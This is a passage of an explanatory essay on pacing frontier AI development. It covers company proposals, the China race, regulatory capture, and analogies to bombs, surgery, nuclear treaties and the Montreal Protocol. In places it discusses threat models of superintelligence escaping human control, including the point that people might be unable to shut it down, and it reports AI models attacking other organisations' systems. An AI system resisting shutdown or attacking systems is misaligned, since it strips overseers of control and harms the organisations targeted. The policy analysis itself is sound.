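Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on the same day. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how intelligent AI may become relative to people and having laboratories prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Their thresholds would cap capability itself, unlike Amodei's waiting period, which limits how fast capability grows.

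### The objections

The most common objection is that China won't stop. Amodei partly accepts this. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because otherwise projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. He wants to protect that lead while using some of it to slow down, and he supports three bills to restrict China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. A 90-day wait that delays each model by 30 days fits within the lead for a while, but repeating it for every generation would eventually use up the lead unless China slowed down too.

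David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", because giant companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators and small ones can't. He also thinks it would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, though, so most of those businesses would be exempt. But safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and rules that exempt those models won't stop a capability from spreading once it is no longer new.

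The companies disagree about competition law. Amodei wants the government's help with it, whereas Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Critics on the right agreed with Altman on that point, and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accused the companies of wanting to suspend the law so that they could "form a cartel". Amodei and Altman could both be right, because they have different measures in mind. A company can decide on its own to admit evaluators, withhold a model or wait 14 days. The legal danger begins when competitors agree to develop more slowly, as they would by making a promise that takes effect only if everyone signs. A law imposing the same wait on everyone would remove that danger, which is one reason to prefer it.

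Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asks why the industry should police itself. Anthropic is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his September essay. Karpf argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, people should take his warnings just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. Some evidence supports this view. Basu reports that on the day the companies signed the White House accord, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded internal safety concerns months before its models attacked other organisations' systems. Amodei himself now says that only a law can ensure that every company complies.

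Others want the companies to act immediately and unilaterally. In September, Sacks told the laboratories to slow down on their own, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know the campaign was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". Häggström, who is far more worried about superintelligence than Sacks is, also thinks that a company on track to destroy the world should stop unconditionally. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin replied in its defence.

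A company that stopped alone would lose its influence over the others and might delay superintelligence very little. But stopping would also be strong evidence that it believed its own warnings, which matters if rivals are in a coordination game and doubt each other's sincerity. Anthropic's steps in November gave weaker evidence of the same kind. They involved some sacrifice, but evidently didn't persuade Sacks, who responded by calling the plan regulatory capture.

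### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration's main answer, the accord of 29 September, contains no capability trigger. Basu writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a single page, which the president called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for something stricter. Sacks said that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

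The administration has gone further in individual cases. In June the White House paused an AI deployment, which the newsletter *AI #173* called "our new reality". But by late October, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the executives' warnings as a political liability, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs*.

In September legislators urged the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders pushed to force a pause and ban the most advanced systems. By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. Calls for restrictions have grown since the midterm elections, which will shift the balance of power in Washington. The companies disagree with some lawmakers about whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to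 keep companies liable for harm even if they have complied with it.

Beijing reacted mainly to the part of the September essay about China. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and had asked Washington to keep China from getting advanced chips. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, quote a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. But China's leaders do not dismiss the risks of AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and Xi Jinping has proposed a global framework for governing AI.

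Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, perhaps through an international standards body. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still, although he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. So far the two governments have agreed on steps towards the incident hotline. IFP recommends that they use their talks to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance.

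Chip controls make those talks harder, even if they also make an American slowdown safer. If the United States asks China to stop at an agreed capability threshold while denying it the chips to get there, China may see the threshold as a way to preserve the American lead. But if the United States reaches the threshold first, it would at least have to stop first, which would give China some evidence of whether the United States keeps such a promise before China has to keep its own.

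## Where do the analogies fail?

Near the end of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares people on the verge of an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". In the passage, reproduced in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, the children have little idea when the bomb will go off, though they can hear a faint ticking if they hold it to an ear. A sensible child would put the bomb down gently, leave the room and find an adult. But there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and "some little idiot is bound to press the ignite button". Chace's *Book review superintelligence* quotes a later line, "Nor is there a grown-up in sight". Bostrom then urges people to put all their resourcefulness into solving the problem.

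Bostrom claims that nobody knows the date, that many people can cause the disaster, and that nobody is in charge. Each claim fits AI up to a point.

AI progress gives more indication of when superintelligence will arrive than ticking gives of when a bomb will explode. Soon after *Superintelligence* appeared, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars, a problem that might be hundreds of years away. Opinion has since moved a long way, and most experts surveyed in 2026 expected AGI this century. A reader of *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's post that quotes Ng, replied that overcrowding on Mars would be easy to see coming, whereas the moment when safety work becomes urgent might pass unnoticed. Events so far support this reply, since it is still unclear whether Anthropic's models have crossed the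 company's own early-warning threshold.

Bostrom also combines a ticking bomb, which will explode whatever the children do, with one that explodes only if somebody triggers it. Superintelligence is closer to the second kind, because it arrives only if developers build it, and their pace affects when. Running for help makes sense if the bomb is ticking, but if other children are holding triggers, a child should first try to persuade them to let go.

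The separate triggers illustrate the unilateralist's curse well, in which one optimist decides for everyone. But Bostrom's little idiot presses the button out of curiosity, whereas even sensible AI developers can bring about a disaster because AI earns them money before it happens. Suppose each of ten developers earns 1 a year from AI and adds one percentage point to the annual chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 50. If all ten stopped, each would give up 1 and avoid an expected loss of 5. A developer that stopped alone would give up 1 and avoid an expected loss of only 0.5, so it keeps going. If AI earned them nothing, as a bomb earns a child nothing, each would gain by stopping even if nobody else did.

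The bomb analogy also fails because a bomb has no plans of its own. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that Bostrom sometimes compares people with gorillas. Both are primates, but people dominate the planet and gorillas are close to extinction. This comparison better explains why people might be unable to shut down a superintelligence once they had built it.

Governments partly fill the role of the adult in the bomb story. Washington licenses chip exports and paused an AI deployment in June 2026, and Beijing can direct its own developers. But no authority stands above the two governments, and each wants the technology for itself. The adult in the story also knows what to do about a bomb, or at least whom to call, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. The companies employ many of the people who are trying to find out, so a government that took over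 would have authority but would still need their expertise.

Finally, a child loses nothing by putting down a bomb, but companies that stopped developing AI would lose revenue, and sick people might miss out on treatments that better AI could have helped discover. Bostrom's 2026 paper focuses on the loss to sick people, and compares developing AI to having an operation rather than playing with a bomb.

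### Roulette or surgery?

Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy argued in the magazine *Nautilus* in 2023 that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls such comparisons misplaced. Someone who declines to play roulette is safe, but forgoing superintelligence is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who expects to live several more months. An operation might kill the patient but could also add many healthy years.

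The comparison with surgery depends on the diagnosis and the odds. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his website, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people alive today can expect longer lives if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the version he posted on LessWrong, he calls this only "plausible", which suits the evidence better. A heart surgeon can quote survival rates from thousands of earlier operations, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so every estimate of the risk rests on judgement.

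Russian roulette is a better analogy than surgery for risks that repeat. A patient usually has a major operation once, while developers build a more capable model every few months, and each one may carry a new risk. Someone who plays roulette with one bullet in six chambers, spinning the cylinder before each turn, has about a 52% chance of dying within four turns.

Bostrom acknowledges that the patient in his analogy is billions of people with different interests. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch than the young and comfortable. Suppose the risk of killing everyone is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula for the best launch date, someone who expects to live another five years should want to launch immediately, while someone who expects to live another sixty should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Bostrom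 therefore thinks that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. He considers the opposing argument that people who have reached about seventy have already had a full life, but rejects it because superintelligence could restore their health.

The medical analogy may also fail because the patients may not share the benefits, and doctors don't normally justify one patient's death by another's long life. One reader of the paper supposed that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get the 1,400-year lives, which would raise average life expectancy by less than five hours. Another pointed out that, in Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrifying. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy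 rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that deliberately killing a random group may be wrong for other reasons. His answer is fair, but it means that life expectancy can't settle the decision.

Surgeons do not normally operate without the patient's consent. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Kulveit objected that Bostrom's patient has no say, because a utilitarian planner decides whether and when to operate. If the operation fails, it also kills everyone who refused it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström insists on informed consent and rejects as paternalistic the idea of giving people radically longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

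If everyone on Earth had to agree, any one person could veto superintelligence forever. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement sets a lower bar. It calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans in the institute's polling wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. This suggests the public has not consented so far, but Americans are only about 4% of the people who would be patients in the surgery analogy.

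Bostrom's patient can choose when to have the operation, but would lose that choice if several surgeons were competing and only the first to operate collected the fee. Suppose the best plan is to wait nine years for a safer technique, and each surgeon has an independent 10% chance every year of going ahead anyway. The chance of waiting the full nine years is 39% with one surgeon and less than 1% with five. Bostrom says that nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives. His comparison can help people think about when they would want it, but it doesn't explain how they could make competing developers wait.

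### The first bomb

The Manhattan Project built a dangerous technology because people feared someone else would build it first. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The fear was reasonable, but in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war and scaled back its support. The Americans didn't know this and were soon working at full speed.

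In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project soon afterwards because its original purpose, to build a bomb before Germany did, was gone. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place ten weeks later. By then the project had other purposes, including defeating Japan, and a large staff who had spent years trying to make the bomb work.

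This is only one case, but it suggests that better intelligence about China might not end an AI race. If American laboratories learned that Beijing wasn't trying to build superintelligence, they would still worry about investors, customers and each other.

The builders of the atomic bomb also had to ask whether it could destroy them, but they had well-understood physics to answer with. AI developers have no comparable equations for predicting what a superintelligence would do. Some of the bomb's builders worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly calculated that it couldn't. But even with that physics, experts still made mistakes. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American test that produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost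 nothing. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

### Nuclear agreements

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country, and no member of the Security Council could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would destroy its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.

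Stalin might have rejected any version of the Baruch Plan, so the order of its steps may not have decided the outcome. But a similar dispute could arise over AI if China had to accept inspections before the United States gave up anything.

Later negotiators made more progress by seeking narrower agreements. The 1963 test ban covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where countries could detect each other's explosions from a distance. It left out underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections. In 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but both then put more warheads on each missile. AI negotiators could face the same problem if they limited chips but not the methods that make each chip more useful.

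Nuclear arms control has a mixed record. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 nuclear weapons in 1986 to roughly 12,000. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and most of the progress came after the two countries had built enough weapons to destroy each other and had nearly done so over Cuba. If the first superintelligence could be decisive or uncontrollable, rivals may have no comparable period in which to learn from a near miss.

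Gan points out that successful agreements relied on terms the parties could check, and that cooperation is easier when few players share a large stake. The United States and China would have both advantages in negotiating a pause. He also cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Inspectors who count missiles also learn where to aim, and those who visit a data centre might learn how to sabotage it or steal what it contains. Gan's estimates of monitoring costs leave this out, so he may underestimate how hard inspections would be to accept.

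### Plutonium and software

In an interview transcribed on Amara, a subtitling site, Bostrom said that arms treaties could have been harder to reach if the weapon had been smaller or less distinctive. AI models are smaller and less distinctive than nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as an amount that might be enough to make a bomb. Producing plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant, and stealing it reduces the owner's stock, whereas someone who steals an AI model makes a perfect copy and leaves the original in place.

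Chips are a better match for plutonium, which is why proposals such as Plan A depend on counting them. But inspectors can tell reactor fuel, usually no more than 5% uranium-235, from weapons material at about 90%, whereas the same chips can answer customers' questions by day and train a forbidden model at night. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also changes slowly, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and better methods halve the number every year, it will need about 3,100 in five years, and a treaty would have to lower its limit just as quickly.

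Attempts to control software alone have a discouraging history. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, copies soon spread abroad, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Encryption runs on any computer, but the largest AI models still need expensive hardware. As long as they do, governments have more than software to control.

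### Ozone, climate and recombinant DNA

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty. Countries ended almost all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Member countries agreed not to trade in the chemicals with non-members. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, later, money to help them switch.

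An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, since few companies can make advanced chips and members could refuse to sell them to outsiders. Substitutes would be harder to find. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, but a weaker AI won't satisfy a government that wants military or economic dominance from superintelligence.

Violations of the ozone treaty could be detected, but only slowly. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The ozone layer could tolerate several years of cheating, but in Gan's main example, the countries can't keep to an AI pause once a breach could become decisive in less than seven months.

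Climate agreements show what happens when restraint is expensive. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, but global carbon dioxide emissions are higher now than they were then. AI companies' safety frameworks are similar, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can rewrite them. But partial participation may achieve much less in AI. Most of the climate problem would be gone if countries responsible for 90% of emissions stopped emitting, whereas one AI developer might still cause the whole disaster after nine others had stopped.

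The microbiologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 had an easier task than either treaty's negotiators. Most of the people who could do the work knew each other, the pause lasted months, and the Asilomar conference gave it a natural end. They could also reduce the danger without giving up the research, by using secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Little money was at stake, since Genentech, the company that started the biotechnology industry, wasn't founded until 1976. The US government then wrote safety rules for the research it funded, so a laboratory that ignored them risked losing its funding.

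Military biology was different. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the Asilomar meeting, without any system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. A professional norm may restrain scientists who want each other's respect, but it does little to restrain a government that can hide its laboratories.

The table compares each case with superintelligence. "Winner" means whoever goes ahead first, or furthest. The ratings are judgements, and some changed over the course of a case.

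| Case | Date known? | Number of holders | Visibility of cheating | Harm to the winner | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children with a bomb | No | Many | High, in one room | Total | None |
| Risky surgery | Patient chooses | One patient, one surgeon | Not relevant | Death or a longer life | Continued illness |
| Manhattan Project | No | A few wartime programmes | Very low | Low for the first bomb | High if the enemy succeeded |
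| US–Soviet arms control | Weapons already existed | Two main ones | High for missiles, lower for warheads | Retaliation | Moderate |
| Montreal Protocol | Damage was gradual | Few producers, many users | High, but slow | Small and shared | Low, with substitutes |
| Climate agreements | Trend known, tipping points not | Almost every country | Fairly high | Gradual and shared | High |
| Asilomar | No | A small field | Fairly high among colleagues | Possible infection | A few months' delay |
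| Superintelligence | No | Few now, perhaps many later | High for big data centres, low for software | Possibly total | High and immediate |

No historical case matches superintelligence on all five points. The most hopeful difference is that the winner could suffer total harm. This gives even a selfish leader a reason to stop, but only if the leader believes in the danger beforehand.

### A race to where?

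People so routinely call AI development a "race" that they may not notice the word is an analogy. A race has a finish line, a prize for crossing it first, and a course whose length doesn't depend on how the runners behave. President Kennedy gave the space race a finish line in 1961 when he promised to land a man on the Moon. Nobody has set one for AI, and companies and governments disagree even about what counts as AGI.

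Bauschard asks what it means to lead in AI. One country could have the best model while another has more AI in its factories, better robots or stronger cyber defences. He argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, holds outside benchmarks, survives countermeasures and lasts beyond the next release.

The race metaphor would fit better if an intelligence explosion made a small lead permanent. But the first country to build superintelligence might lose control of it, whereas a runner is safe after winning. A country that is behind might also attack the leader, which runners don't do. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming lead could look to China like "a closing window", and he cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

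"Arms race" is a more accurate term than "race" for much of what governments are doing, because an arms race has no finish line and each side's progress prompts the other to respond. It also leads to different advice, since sprinting makes sense near a finish line but a country in an arms race can gain from an agreed limit.

### Do metaphors change policy?

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and reviewed how metaphors affect technology policy. He found that metaphors can influence what inventors build, what researchers study, which problems governments take up, how officials frame them, and how courts apply the law. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons draws attention to rivalry between states and the spread of weapons, while comparing it to electricity draws attention to industry, jobs and inequality.

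Some analogies have lasting effects. The US military described the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of war like land or sea, and Maas links this description to the creation of US Cyber Command and to the way lawyers apply the laws of war to hacking. Comparisons with existing organisations also matter, because people who propose an atomic energy agency for AI are thinking of inspections, while those who propose a CERN, the European physics laboratory, are thinking of joint research.

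The effects of analogies can be modest, though. In a 2011 experiment by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, which Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups favoured it. Historical cases such as cyberspace are also hard to interpret, because officials who already wanted a military command had good reason to adopt a military metaphor.

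*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors from more than 12,000 Americans, some of whom described AI itself as a child. One compared it to a toddler who will grow older, and another to a child whose mother raises it to become president. In Bostrom's story, people are the children and AI is the bomb. Someone who thinks of AI as a child will want to bring it up well, rather than keep everyone from touching it as they would a bomb.

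*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) argues that modern AI is a fundamentally new kind of thing, and that articles calling it "just like X" can mislead general readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that metaphors can limit understanding and influence which policies people prefer. But analogies are hard to avoid. The Rockefeller Foundation observes that people facing something unfamiliar tend to look for familiar past situations, and asks whether a new case is "more like Munich or more like Korea". American officials debating Vietnam in the 1960s made both of those comparisons, which supported fighting, and also one to France's earlier defeat there, which supported staying out.

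Even clear definitions can be evaded or become outdated. Maas gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty, which banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send them through space without technically putting them in orbit. In the 1990s, American export controls defined "high-performance computers" by fixed thresholds that soon became outdated. A treaty that defined superintelligence by today's models or chip counts could fail in the same ways.

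### What a good analogy can do

The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises Maas's view that no metaphor is strictly right or wrong, but that policymakers should choose carefully. He suggests asking which features an analogy highlights, which it hides, what other comparisons were possible, and which policies each one favours. The bomb analogy hides the profit and favours stopping at once. Grace's analogy of wooden horses that might contain either treasure or enemy agents includes the profit, so it better explains why cities keep dragging them in.

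An analogy can also disprove a sweeping claim. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence when nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This example shows that Fearon's objection isn't enough to dismiss superintelligence, but not that superintelligence is likely. Similarly, the nuclear treaties disprove the claim that hostile powers never accept limits on decisive weapons, but they don't show how likely the United States and China are to accept limits on AI.

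Negotiators can draw on different historical cases for different parts of an agreement. They could set limits where each side can detect a breach, as the 1963 test ban did, and make it costly to stay outside, as the Montreal Protocol did. Asilomar suggests acting while few people can do the work and little money depends on it. AI still has few frontier developers, but a great deal of money already depends on their work.
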